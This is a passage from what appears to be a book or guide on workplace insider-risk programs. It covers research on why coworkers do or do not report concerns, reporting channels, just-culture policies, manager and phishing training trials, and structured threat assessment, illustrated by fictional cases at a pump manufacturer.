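The hub at the pump manufacturer looked into Colin because his team leader, Ruth, filled in a form, which few employees ever do. Yet colleagues often turn out to have noticed something before a serious incident, and reviews of past cases give some idea of how much they knew.

### What coworkers knew beforehand

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) found that somebody besides the insider knew at least part of the plan in 85 percent of 23 incidents at US banks and other finance companies. In 74 percent of the incidents, however, the people who knew included accomplices or others who stood to gain, who were unlikely to alert security. Coworkers knew in only 22 percent, so there were probably fewer missed warnings than the 85 percent figure suggests.

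The U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study* of computer sabotage covers 49 attacks, many by former employees who wanted revenge. Four in five of these insiders had worried someone before the attack, nearly always at work. The worrying behavior included lateness, absences, arguments and poor performance, and in 74 percent of these cases it had already led to consequences. The organization therefore often knew about the behavior and had responded to it, so another report from a colleague would have added little.

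Later reviews cover other kinds of harm. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Defense Department. It draws on public sources with many gaps, so it may undercount the warnings. *Trends and Recommendations* (Densley and Peterson, 2026) covers 653 incidents from 2000 to 2025 in which current or former employees killed people at US workplaces.

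| Cases | Somebody noticed worrying behavior | Somebody knew of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 23 bank and finance incidents | 27% of insiders (39% of those with data) | 85%, but coworkers in only 22% |
| 49 acts of computer sabotage | 80% | 31%; coworkers in about 20% |
| 83 thefts of defense material | 39% | Nearly 25% of perpetrators told someone uninvolved |
| 653 workplace killings | 50.5% | 9.6% of perpetrators revealed their intent |

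The middle column is weak evidence for more reporting. Like the statistics behind the critical path, it lacks a comparison with employees who did no harm, and witnesses remember odd behavior more readily after a killing. Knowledge of a plan is a much better reason to report, but it is rarer. In both computer-crime studies, coworkers knew of a plan in about one case in five, so colleagues could have stopped at most roughly a fifth of those incidents by reporting a plan.

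Some of the people who know most about an employee's worrying behavior are outside the company. Before one employee of a plastics company shot his supervisor and five others, he phoned his girlfriend and threatened to do it. She had heard such threats before and didn't believe him. The Secret Service studied 173 mass attacks in public places and found that most attackers had caused concern among relatives, friends, neighbors or coworkers, according to Security Magazine's *Secret Service report examines mass violence trends over 5 years*. A company can at least make sure that its switchboard operators know what to do when a frightened relative calls.

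### Why people keep quiet

The most detailed account of employees' failure to report colleagues comes from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research center on personnel security. In *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) studied employees with security clearances. Federal policy requires these employees to report colleagues' behavior that might endanger classified information. The Defense Department's rules listed 13 areas of concern, including debt, drinking, sexual behavior and mental disorders.

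Earlier PERSEREC studies had found that this rule produced little information. Among 864 cases in which the government revoked a clearance, coworkers supplied 1 percent or less of the relevant information. Supervisors supplied 13 percent in the armed forces but only 4 or 5 percent among civilians and contractors. Asking people directly hardly helped. In a random sample of Defense Department reinvestigations, coworkers gave relevant information in 1 percent of the cases where they were interviewed, and supervisors in 3 percent. This may be partly because most people with a clearance have probably done nothing worth reporting.

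To find out why reports were so rare, Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security officials and other managers at 20 federal agencies. They also held six focus groups, with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees, at two military installations and an intelligence agency. The sample was small, and security staff at each site invited the participants, who may have liked the security office more than most of their colleagues did. If these participants were reluctant to report, the average employee is probably more reluctant.

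The participants accepted the duty to report and said they would readily report a real threat. But they didn't know which personal problems counted, and many couldn't see what a divorce or a drinking habit had to do with espionage. One supervisor said of alcohol and emotional problems that "for every case that is reported, 100 are not." The figure is a guess, but it shows that not reporting seemed normal to someone whose job included it.

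Colleagues also feared what a report would do to the person reported. An employee who loses a clearance may also lose their job, and one participant joked that going to Security was "the death penalty". Supervisors said that human resources had a range of responses while Security had only two, so they preferred to handle a drinking problem themselves. This is sometimes kind and sensible, but officials in the interviews complained that supervisors often played a problem down until it was too late to help the employee or prevent a breach.

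Others doubted that reporting did any good. One supervisor had forced herself to tell an investigator that a colleague shouldn't hold a clearance. The investigators dismissed her concern, the colleague soon had a breakdown, and the supervisor said she would think two or three times before speaking up again. Employees also believed that senior people escaped discipline. Densley and Peterson describe a worse failure at an arts school, where a custodian killed a coworker and a supervisor. The school had kept the man on even after one victim told administrators he feared for his life and other custodians refused to share shifts with the man.

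Fear of retaliation has some basis too. Wood and Marshall-Mies cite a 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees, in which 18 percent said they had recently seen serious fraud, waste or abuse. Half of them reported it, and two-fifths of those who did said they had then suffered retaliation or been threatened with it. People were more likely to report more serious wrongdoing. Of those who saw someone take a bribe or kickback, 78 percent reported it, compared with 35 percent of those who saw someone use an official position for personal benefit. The first figure is uncertain, however, because only 23 people had seen a bribe.

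Colleagues also stay silent because each can leave the reporting to the others. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like a seizure on an intercom. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear, 85 percent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. One of PERSEREC's participants described a colleague who reeked of alcohol in the elevator and said that everyone knew. People may leave such a problem unreported because they know others are aware of it.

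Two spy cases from the 1980s show how much a witness's explanation for a colleague's behavior can affect whether they report it. A coworker saw Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst, carry a package of top secret papers to his car on a Friday afternoon and reported it, which led to Pollard's arrest. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a Navy spy, knew that he took classified papers home and saw him copying a sensitive communications line. They assumed he was keeping up with his work and said nothing. Clearer rules might not have helped with Whitworth, because taking classified papers home was an obvious violation.

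People's statements about whether they would report a coworker are a poor guide to whether they do. In a survey that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, four-fifths of the public said they would report a coworker who broke security rules, though half of them would first ask the person to stop. Actual reporting probably depends more on the team. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) argue that employees who are unsure whether to speak look to their supervisor and coworkers for guidance. They predicted that an ethical supervisor would encourage reporting more where coworkers also seemed ethical. If that is right, a memo from the head of security will do little in a team that shuns people who report.

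### What PERSEREC recommended, and what it found later

Wood and Marshall-Mies advised the Defense Department to narrow what employees must report to a short list of serious security behaviors. The list would include examples and be tested on ordinary staff. Supervisors would refer people with personal problems to an employee assistance program. Security managers would acknowledge each report, tell the reporter the outcome where they could, and keep the reporter's name confidential on request.

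ODNI's *Personnel Security*, a web page from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, still offers a short list of serious behaviors that require "little or no speculation" to recognize. It gives the same reason as the focus groups, which is that people who have to make a judgment call often report nothing. In a later study, PERSEREC (2019) interviewed experts who also wanted clearer policy, training built on realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some wanted to hold people accountable for failing to report. That could easily backfire, because a witness who had already waited a month would then have a reason to stay silent.

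The 2003 study could not estimate how many reportable events went unreported, because no agency tracked them. In *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019), Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues estimated this using serious events that the Defense Department had already recorded elsewhere, such as positive drug tests, criminal investigations and alleged sexual assaults. They checked whether a matching entry appeared in the personnel security system within one, two or six months. Between 65 and 99 percent of the events had no such entry, depending on the kind of event and how they matched it. For positive drug tests, the figure was at least 91 percent.

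Coworkers are not to blame for these figures, because a laboratory or an investigator had already told some part of the department about each event, and a commander or security manager then failed to pass it on. Dickerhoof and colleagues recommended connecting the databases so that reporting the clearest cases would no longer depend on anyone's discretion. A private company should likewise check that its departments forward what they know before it asks employees to watch one another.

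### Five ways to pass on one remark

Nadia, the colleague who heard Colin say that the company would soon find out what he was worth, told Ruth. She had other choices, and Colin could have come forward himself. The table sets out the likely effects of each channel, which are judgments based on the interviews and cases above, not measurements.

| Channel | Volume of reports | Quality | Follow-up |
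|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | High for everyday problems, but many go no further | Good, because the manager knows the person and the work | Quick, unless the manager ignores it or is involved |
| Hotline | Low for security concerns | Depends on the questions the operator asks | Slower, through a case number |
| Anonymous form | Can be high if the form is easy to find | Uneven, with more rumor | Hard without a way to write back |
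| Named contact | Limited by how many people know the contact | Good, because the contact can ask questions at once | Best, while the contact stays in the job |
| Self-report | High where people expect fair treatment | Often the best on facts, though the person may play them down | Immediate |

Ruth could put the remark in context because she knew about the lost promotion. She could also have decided that Colin was just venting and kept it to herself. Going through a manager is even riskier when the manager gains from the behavior. Randazzo and colleagues describe a currency trader who hid losses of more than $600 million at an investment bank. Auditors raised concerns about him, but they reported to the same supervisor he did. They were told to stop, in case the trader became frustrated and quit.

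A hotline would have let the remark bypass Ruth. The operator, who often works for an outside firm, writes down the account, gives the caller a case number and sends a summary to the company. More than half of the 20 agencies in PERSEREC's study had access to at least one hotline, but employees rarely if ever used hotlines for security concerns. Most were for reporting fraud, waste and abuse, and a caller worried about a resentful engineer might not think any of those words applied.

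An anonymous form protects Nadia less than it seems to. If she was the only person who heard Colin's remark, he will know who reported him as soon as anyone asks him about it. The hub also can't ask her for his exact words or tone unless the form gives her a code for reading and answering messages later. Anonymity is most useful for reporting conduct that many people saw, or for reporting a powerful executive.

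Some of PERSEREC's participants said they would never take a colleague's problem to a stranger. Others already knew people in the security office and would go straight to them. A named contact, such as the program's analyst, can build trust by visiting teams before anything goes wrong. An employee who isn't sure whether a colleague's behavior matters can also talk it through with the contact before naming the colleague. But a company with only one trusted contact loses this channel when that person leaves or goes on vacation.

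The security managers told Wood and Marshall-Mies that self-reports were the most common kind, though many came just before a reinvestigation, when employees expected to be questioned anyway. Colin could have reported himself by telling Ruth on the first Monday that he had copied 300 drawings too many. Whether employees report themselves depends heavily on what happened to the last person who did.

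Most companies need several of these channels, and Densley and Peterson recommend an anonymous route, a digital portal and a way to report in person. All should lead to the same intake log so that the hub can connect separate reports about one person. *Implementing Effective Reporting Programs for K–12 School Safety Efforts* (Moore, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats getting reports to the right team and persuading people to make them as separate tasks.

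### What aviation does about honest mistakes

Aviation has a long-running system for getting people to report their own errors. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an approach clearance and flew into a mountain in Virginia on the way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

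The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the following year NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes what went wrong and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip.
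2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person to clarify it.
3. They send back the strip with a date stamp, as proof of filing, and remove identifying details from the report.
4. They add the anonymous version to a public database and alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

The FAA can't use a pilot's report to punish the pilot unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot filed the report within 10 days, the error was inadvertent, the case didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. This is close to a just culture, in which an organization treats honest mistakes differently from recklessness and intentional violations.

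Much of this would apply to an analyst who emails a customer file to the wrong address. The company can promise in writing not to discipline employees for accidental exposures they report within, say, two hours of noticing them, and it can send a dated receipt for each report. The promise should hold even if monitoring software also catches the email. Otherwise, an employee who suspects the software has already raised an alert gains nothing by reporting the mistake. The promise must not cover deliberate copying, or a thief could file a report to avoid discipline if caught.

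Anonymity works less well for data breaches than for aviation. By the time NASA removes a pilot's name, the flight is usually over, but an exposed file may still be in a stranger's inbox. The security team has to know at once who sent what to whom so it can ask the recipient to delete the file. The company may also have to notify a regulator, in the European Union usually within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The employee's protection therefore has to come from the promise about discipline. But like the FAA in 1975, the company can punish the people who confess to it. It could let somebody outside the employee's chain of command decide whether the promise applies, and remove names before sharing the lesson with other teams.

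### Asking about conduct, not about people

The wording of a request for reports affects what comes in. A company might write this on its reporting form:

> Please tell us if you have seen someone try to get a colleague's password, bypass a security control or enter a restricted area without permission. Tell us at once if you have heard someone threaten to hurt a person or damage our systems. Describe what you saw or heard, and when. You don't need to know the reason, and there may be a good one. We will reply within two working days. If you are worried about how a colleague is coping, you don't need this form. You can talk to them, or call the employee assistance program for advice.

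Several of these examples come from Randazzo and colleagues' list of behavior that deserves a closer look. A witness can answer without guessing at anyone's motives, and the hub can check most answers against a log or another witness. The following version asks for something else:

> Is anyone on your team disloyal, unstable or always criticizing management? Be especially alert to colleagues with family overseas or a history of depression. You know your coworkers best. If something feels wrong, report it.

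The hub can't verify a report that somebody seems disloyal, so it would collect opinions about unpopular people. In the United States, the company would also invite discrimination claims by singling people out over national origin or illness. Federal labor law also protects most private-sector employees when they complain together about pay or conditions. The practical damage might be worse, because an employee with depression who reads this will conclude that it is safer to tell nobody.

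Copying a government list can accidentally bring in the same problem. DCSA (2021) tells cleared contractors to watch for people who open information they don't need, ask about things outside their job, or work hours that don't fit it. It also lists failing to report foreign travel or contact with foreign nationals, which breaks a rule cleared employees have agreed to follow. At an ordinary company with no such rule, including that item amounts to a suggestion to watch colleagues who have relatives abroad. Even the neutral items need checking. Colin's Sunday hours looked odd until the head of engineering explained them.

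Researchers disagree about how much to ask employees to report. Densley and Peterson want prompts to cover sudden personality changes and concerns about a colleague's mental state, because so few killers announced their plans. Wood and Marshall-Mies would leave personal problems out of mandatory reporting, because people won't report them anyway. They are addressing different harms, and a company can respect both views by describing the conduct to report in each case. Before one of the killings, coworkers had noticed that the man was forgetful and couldn't finish basic tasks, and he hadn't slept for three days. A colleague can mention such things to a manager or counselor without offering a diagnosis. Once he threatened to come back with a gun, the report belonged with security and the police.

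### Mistaken and malicious reports

Many honest reports will turn out to be wrong, and a few people will use the channel to settle scores. Figures from general ethics hotlines give a rough idea of how often reports are substantiated. According to Security Magazine's *New Research* (2019), the hotline vendor NAVEX Global found that 41 percent of harassment reports were. The rest weren't necessarily false, since harassment often happens without witnesses. A report that someone bypassed a security control should be easier to prove or disprove.

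The hub can handle both kinds of report in much the same way at first. It asks what the reporter saw personally, how they came to see it, and whether they have any dispute with the person they reported. Then it looks for one fact it can confirm without opening a personnel file. If Colin's rival for the promotion had reported him for stealing drawings, both the download count and the rival's motive would still have been worth checking, because a report can be true even when the reporter holds a grudge. In the reinvestigations PERSEREC reviewed, former spouses gave relevant information in 16 percent of the cases where Defense Department investigators interviewed them, far more often than coworkers did.

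An anonymous accusation should start a check but never justify a sanction by itself. The company should discipline a reporter only if it can show that they knew the report was false. If it punishes people for being mistaken, honest colleagues will stop reporting long before a determined liar does, because the liar can switch to the anonymous form.

### The case against peer reporting

The psychologist Theodore Sarbin argued in 2001, in a paper that Wood and Marshall-Mies summarize, that asking employees to inform on one another is both futile and mistaken. Children learn that loyalty to friends is good and snitching is shameful, and a security directive won't undo that. Adults at work also avoid conflict by not commenting on each other's drinking or spending. A person who breaks this code may become an outcast even when the written rules support reporting. Sarbin also rejected the assumption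 behind the government's policy, that bad conduct in private reveals a flawed character, which makes betrayal more likely. Psychologists had found since the 1920s that people who behave badly in one situation often behave well in another.

This argument is persuasive about private troubles. It fits what the focus groups said, and a company that collects gossip about drinking will lose its employees' trust while learning little about who might steal from it. Even people who want more reporting see the danger. Route Fifty's *Secret Service and CERT analyze insider threats* (2004) quotes a warning in the banking study that an environment of mistrust would be counterproductive, and that employees should understand that they also benefit from preventing attacks.

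The argument is much weaker for making threats, stealing passwords and removing papers from the building. Sarbin made an exception for flagrant cases such as Pollard's, and the focus groups did not object to reporting them. Silence can also damage trust. The custodians who refused to share shifts with a violent colleague can't have had much faith in their school after it ignored them.

Reporting a colleague can also get them help. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, said in a prison interview that he wished somebody had told his supervisor he was struggling, and that this would have stopped him, "at least for a while". His account is weak evidence, since he had an obvious reason to share the blame. But a colleague who thinks a report will lead to counseling has far less reason to stay silent than one who expects a dismissal. When a report about someone's drinking goes directly to the people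 who decide on clearances, as it could under the rules Sarbin criticized, keeping quiet is a reasonable choice.

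## Training managers and staff

An employee who worries about a colleague can offer help or tell someone, and ODNI's advice to bystanders encourages both, as long as nobody puts themselves in danger. A manager can also adjust the person's work, for example by moving a deadline or sharing out tasks, which can sometimes fix a problem before it needs to go to the hub. NCSC (2024), the US counterintelligence center, suggests that supervisors make positive deterrence part of how they manage.

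Managers can notice a change only if they know what is normal for each person. Ruth could tell that Colin's silence meant something because she knew he used to speak in meetings. A manager who had taken over the team a month earlier couldn't have. This is a particular problem at companies that grow faster than they can find experienced managers. The next step is usually a private conversation, and the hard part is knowing what to ask, what to leave alone and what to pass on.

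### A missed deadline, a grievance and an access request

Marta runs the purchasing team at a pump manufacturer. One of her buyers, Dev, has missed a deadline for the first time in four years. He told her last week that he had filed a grievance over his pay grade. This morning IT asked her to approve his request to open the folder of engineering drawings, which buyers rarely need.

Marta starts with the work: "The supplier comparison didn't arrive on Friday, and that isn't like you. Is something making things harder at the moment?" Dev says his father has had a stroke and he spends most evenings at the hospital. She doesn't ask for medical details. She moves the deadline to Thursday, gives two of the suppliers to another buyer, and tells him that HR can explain family leave. She also gives him the number of the employee assistance program and tells him she won't know whether he calls.

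She says only that HR is dealing with the grievance and that it won't affect how she treats him. She doesn't ask him to justify it. CDSE, the Pentagon's security training center, teaches in its *Insider Threat Awareness Briefing* (2024) that using legitimate whistleblowing channels is not the action of an insider threat. An ordinary pay grievance deserves the same treatment.

Then Marta asks Dev what she would ask any buyer: "I have a request from you for the drawings folder. Which job is it for?" If he says a supplier needs the dimensions of one valve housing, she can check with engineering and approve only that file. If he can't name a job, she doesn't approve the request, and she reports it and his answer to the hub. She doesn't mention his father's stroke, because it has no bearing on whether he needs the drawings.

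Marta shouldn't promise Dev complete confidentiality, because she would have to report a threat. She also shouldn't search his computer or hint that she suspects him. If she had learned that he had already copied drawings without a reason, she should have called the hub before talking to him.

### What official courses teach

CDSE is part of DCSA, and cleared contractors can use its courses to meet their legal training requirement. The basic course for all staff, *Insider Threat Awareness*, covers leaks, accidental spills, espionage, sabotage and violence. Students watch a drama called *Betrayed*, about an intelligence employee named Doug. A coworker, Gayle, thinks she saw him photographing documents with his phone. Another, Tom, attributes Doug's behavior to his divorce and refuses to report a friend over vague suspicions. Instead, he tells Doug how his behavior looks to others. An investigator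 later complains that this warned Doug, and says they were lucky that he panicked and made a handover that got him caught. Students then consider which signs the team saw, what excuses each person made, and when they would have called security.

Tom's mistake in this film was to reveal a suspicion of spying, but a nervous supervisor may wrongly conclude that it is safer not to talk to a struggling employee at all. The course needs a second film in which the divorce really does explain the employee's behavior.

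Awareness training also has too much to cover. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Insider Threat Program* page, there are about 130 official risk indicators, far more than any employee will remember.

People who run insider-risk programs have had more practice than managers. CDSE's five-day course for analysts has students follow simulated cases from the first report to a response. CDSE (2025) announced an upcoming course for supervisors and military commanders, with realistic scenarios and material on how leaders' actions affect risk. But the DCSA letter of May 2026 lists no required course specifically for managers. Managers can also use optional material in DCSA's online library, including bulletins on burnout and difficult conversations and a job aid on fairness at work. CDSE also publishes discussion guides for its video series, which the U.S. Army's *CDSE Launches New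 Training Video* recommends for sessions led by supervisors.

CDSE recorded more than 5.5 million course completions in its director's first year. In CDSE (2026), the director cites strong enrollment, high satisfaction and repeat use as signs that the training is right for its audience. Those figures show that people take the courses and like them, but not whether the courses change behavior.

### Trials of training supervisors to be fair

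Some of the better evidence on training managers comes from research on fairness rather than security. In *Increasing Citizenship Behavior Within a Labor Union*, Skarlicki and Latham (1996) trained officers of a Canadian union to treat members fairly and explain decisions, and compared their members with those of untrained officers. Three months later, the trained officers' members saw the union as fairer and did more for it than it required.

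The two researchers repeated the study in *Leadership Training in Organizational Justice to Increase Citizenship Behavior Within a Labor Union* (1997), with 25 leaders and 177 members, and got the same result. It is the only replication recorded in *Increasing citizenship behavior within a labor union*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. Two positive results from the same pair are encouraging, but 25 leaders are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. Neither study assigned leaders to training at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Union officers also have less power over members' pay and careers than managers have over staff.

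According to Ohio State University's *Pay Cuts Lead To Worker Insomnia, But Supervisor Training Helps* (2006), Jerald Greenberg studied 467 nurses at four hospitals owned by one company. The company was moving nurses from hourly pay to salaries, which cut their pay by about 10 percent. Two hospitals made the change first. Greenberg trained supervisors at one of these and at one of the two where pay hadn't changed yet, in two four-hour sessions on consecutive days. He taught them to be polite, show emotional support, avoid intimidation, explain decisions fully and make themselves available to talk.

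After the pay cut, the nurses' average insomnia score rose from about 3 to 6 on a 7-point scale. In the four weeks after the training, the score fell steeply among nurses whose supervisors had taken part and only slightly among the others. Six months later, nurses with trained supervisors slept almost as well as those who had kept their pay. The university gives no figure for this recovery, but going from near the top of the scale to almost normal is a large improvement for eight hours of training.

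However, only one hospital had both the pay cut and trained supervisors, so anything else that changed there, such as the arrival of a popular head nurse, could also have helped the nurses sleep. Studying 467 people does little to solve this problem, because the comparison is really between a few hospitals. *Training supervisors to support veterans at work* (2020) shows that a stronger design is practical. It describes a randomized trial of supervisor training in 35 organizations, which also measured employees' sleep and stress.

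### The phishing trial

The best test of security training for ordinary staff concerns phishing, the emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly divided them into five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either general or about that email, and either plain text or a set of questions. People in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

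Training helped, but barely. Trained groups clicked on average 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, or 17 fewer clicks for every 1,000 emails. The subject of the email mattered far more, as some of the results show:

| Fake email about | Untrained group who clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| A problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| An Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
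| Enrollment in benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| A traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| A change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An attacker can raise the click rate on phishing emails by more than ten times the amount that training lowers it by writing about vacations instead of benefits. By the eighth month, 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but finishing a plain-text page brought no such benefit, which is some evidence that the questions in the interactive sessions helped.

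All employees also had to take a yearly online security course, much of it about phishing. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently someone had taken it and how often they clicked on phishing links. This part of the study wasn't randomized. Because the course was compulsory, there was also no group that had never taken it, so the researchers could have missed a lasting benefit from a person's first course. But the result gives employers little reason to think that repeating the course every year protects anyone.

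In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that training people who clicked on phishing emails didn't make them more resistant, and may have made them more likely to click again. But employees who reported suspicious emails helped the company spot new phishing campaigns quickly. They kept reporting over long periods, and the extra work for the company was acceptable.

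### What the trials mean for insider incidents

The phishing results apply directly to manipulated insiders, but less to malicious insiders or to whether people report a colleague. A phishing email catches a busy person in a few seconds, whereas someone like Gayle has weeks to decide what to do. She may also be unsure which behavior to report, as people in PERSEREC's focus groups often were, and a course can teach that. Ho and colleagues didn't test whether training led people to report more phishing emails, which would have been a closer comparison to reporting a colleague.

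Phishing training reaches people moments after a mistake and can show them exactly what they missed. Insider-risk courses lack these advantages. An employee who takes one in January may see nothing worrying until October, if ever, and may never learn whether they judged it correctly. If phishing training barely works even with these advantages, employers shouldn't expect much from an annual slide presentation on insider risk.

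The fairness trials offer encouraging but indirect evidence. Stress and resentment are both on the critical path, so a manager who reduces them might prevent an occasional theft or act of sabotage. But the researchers measured sleep, opinions and voluntary effort, not incidents. If five employees in 10,000 do serious harm, a trial would need roughly 94,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that training had halved the number. An employer can justify this kind of training without proof that it prevents incidents, because better sleep for nurses is worth having anyway.

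### Formats with better support

Practice with feedback seems to train managers better than slides. Managers could rehearse a conversation like Marta's in pairs, and someone from HR or the hub could comment afterward. Some of the cases should be innocent, so that managers also practice deciding that nothing needs reporting. At the pump manufacturer, giving 60 managers eight hours of this training would take 480 working hours, while a one-hour yearly course for all 900 employees takes 900. Cleared contractors have to give the yearly course, but other companies can keep it short and spend the time on managers.

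Reminders may work as well as lessons. In a follow-up by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), employees who received training did no better than those who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed another phishing test. Ho and colleagues conclude from this that much of the benefit comes from reminding people that phishing exists. They also note that making training compulsory or offering rewards doesn't seem to improve it. Because the warning emails relied partly on fear, a company that copies them should send the reminder without the threat.

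The timing of a reminder probably matters too. Greenberg trained supervisors just after a pay cut, when their staff most needed support, and thought the timing was part of why the training worked. HR could similarly send managers a half-page of advice whenever it announces a pay change or turns someone down for promotion. The access approval form could ask which job the access is for, so that the approver doesn't have to remember to ask. Nobody has shown that such prompts reduce insider incidents, but they cost little and don't depend on anyone remembering a course from months before.

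## Assessing a concern and choosing a response

Once the hub has opened a case, it must judge whether the person is likely to do harm and what would make that less likely. This work, called threat assessment, began as a way to prevent stalking, workplace killings and attacks on public figures. A US Justice Department paper from the Office of Justice Programs grouped these as "targeted violence", meaning violence against a particular person or group. Insider-risk programs have since applied the method to theft and sabotage.

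Threat assessment and insider-risk work still differ in scope, according to *Examining Best Practices in Threat Assessment from an Insider Threat Perspective* by Allen, Parsons and colleagues. Threat assessors mostly deal with violence, including in schools and public places, while insider-risk staff also deal with espionage, fraud and sabotage. Interviews with 13 threat assessment professionals showed that the two groups refer cases to each other. A team that monitors network activity may alert threat assessors to an employee whose online behavior is worrying. Threat assessors may ask for closer monitoring of someone who has a grievance and the skill to retaliate with a cyberattack.

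### From facts to a plan

CISA's *Assessing Insider Threats*, a web page for organizations building a program, recommends quickly screening each report before any full assessment. If the screening finds no cause for concern, a manager may still follow up for reasons unrelated to risk. If somebody is in immediate danger, the team skips the assessment, starts the emergency plan and calls security or the police. All other reports get a full assessment, which should be "holistic, respectful, and focused on helping the person of concern".

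At the pump manufacturer, the open case concerns 300 drawings that Colin downloaded for a pump he has never worked on. The case team could work through it in this order:

1. *Facts.* The team writes down what it knows, with a source and date for each item. Colin downloaded the drawings over two weekends. He told Nadia that the company would soon find out what he was worth. "Colin is disgruntled" doesn't go on this list because it is a conclusion.
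2. *Grievance.* He lost a promotion and has formally disputed the decision.
3. *Intent.* The only evidence is the remark to Nadia, which could be a threat, a boast or a hint that he plans to resign.
4. *Capability and access.* He can open the drawings, but the company has blocked bulk copying for the whole engineering department, so he would find it hard to take them all now.
5. *Stressors.* The team knows about the promotion. It doesn't search his private life for more.
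6. *Protective factors.* These are circumstances that make harm less likely. Colin is using the grievance process, which suggests he still hopes for a fair answer from the company.
7. *Other explanations.* The team lists the innocent reasons he might have had and looks for facts that would tell them apart.
8. *Level of concern, plan and review date.* The team settles on medium for now, and agrees to look again in a week.

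Busy teams are more likely to skip the seventh step than any other. If Colin selected the wrong folder, the 300 files would have arrived in the same batch as the supplier's drawings. If he meant to take them to a competitor, there might be copies on a USB drive or in a private email account. If he wanted them for work of his own, he would probably have opened and edited them since.

The analyst preserves the logs, which show that Colin downloaded the files separately, has opened many of them since and has sent none outside the company. The head of engineering then asks him about them. The promotion he lost was to lead the redesign of that pump, and he has spent his Sundays on his own redesign, kept on his work laptop, to show what he could do. The hub reduces its level of concern to low, removes his access to drawings he should have asked for, and sets a review for two months later. If the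 files had turned up on a personal drive, the same grievance and remark would have been more worrying, and the hub would have had good reason to start a formal investigation.

Careful wording makes this kind of testing easier. BTAC's *Objective Reporting* (2025), a bulletin from a Pentagon team of threat analysts, advises insider-risk staff to write "He shook his leg frequently" instead of "He was anxious", and "She smelled of alcohol" instead of "She was intoxicated". A second witness can confirm or dispute the recommended versions. The bulletin also cites laboratory research from the 1960s to suggest that words carry only 7 percent of what people communicate about their feelings, and posture and movement 55 percent. A hub would do better to ignore those ratios, because people shake their legs for many reasons and what Colin said to Nadia is far more useful than his posture.

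### Profiles, scores and structured judgment

CISA tells teams to base assessments on "behaviors, not profiles". A profile lists characteristics that past offenders tended to share, and it fails because many harmless people share them too. A profile built around lost promotions would also miss a thief who was content but had received a good offer. A single profile would also have to cover spies, vengeful administrators and violent custodians, who have different motives and leave different traces.

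An automated score replaces the profile with a running total, adding points for things like late logins and large downloads. It can rank thousands of employees with little effort, and CISA accepts that such analysis detects insiders sooner, but it still wants an experienced investigator to check the data and supply the context. Colin's Sunday hours and 1,900 downloads would have given him a very high score, because the software had no record that his boss had asked for most of them.

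Structured professional judgment is a compromise between a formula and an expert's instinct. The assessor rates each item on a fixed list of factors that research has linked to harm, using written criteria, and then makes an overall judgment instead of adding up points. PERSEREC's *Structured Professional Judgment Tools* (2020), a white paper for insider-risk hubs, explains that the result is a category, such as high, medium or low, which the assessor can change as new information arrives. The method can't make up for missing or inaccurate data.

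*Workplace Assessment of Targeted Violence Risk* (Meloy, White and Hart, 2013) describes the WAVR-21, a 21-item guide to assessing the risk that someone will plan and carry out violence at work. Five items are red flags: a motive for violence, violent fantasies, stated intent, access to weapons with the skill to use them, and preparation for an attack. The assessor marks each item absent, present or prominent, and notes any recent change. One item covers the workplace's contribution to the problem and another covers protective factors, because assessors tend to overpredict violence and to blame personality for what circumstances caused. The designers rejected a statistical formula partly because there was too little data on workplace attacks to build one, and partly because a person's risk changes over time.

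Many programs similarly use the critical path as a list of things to ask about. This is sensible because PERSEREC calls it a descriptive framework, not a predictive model. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes scoring software that the path's developers built from it. An analyst answers questions about an employee, and the software calculates a score and compares it with those of known offenders. A new case takes about two hours. Colleagues complained that this was too long, so the developers also produced a shorter version.

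### How well assessors agree

If two trained people assess the same employee and reach different conclusions, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers therefore usually test assessment tools first by giving several assessors the same case files. They often report agreement as a coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement. A coefficient of 0.6 means that roughly 60 percent of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the cases, and the rest from the assessors.

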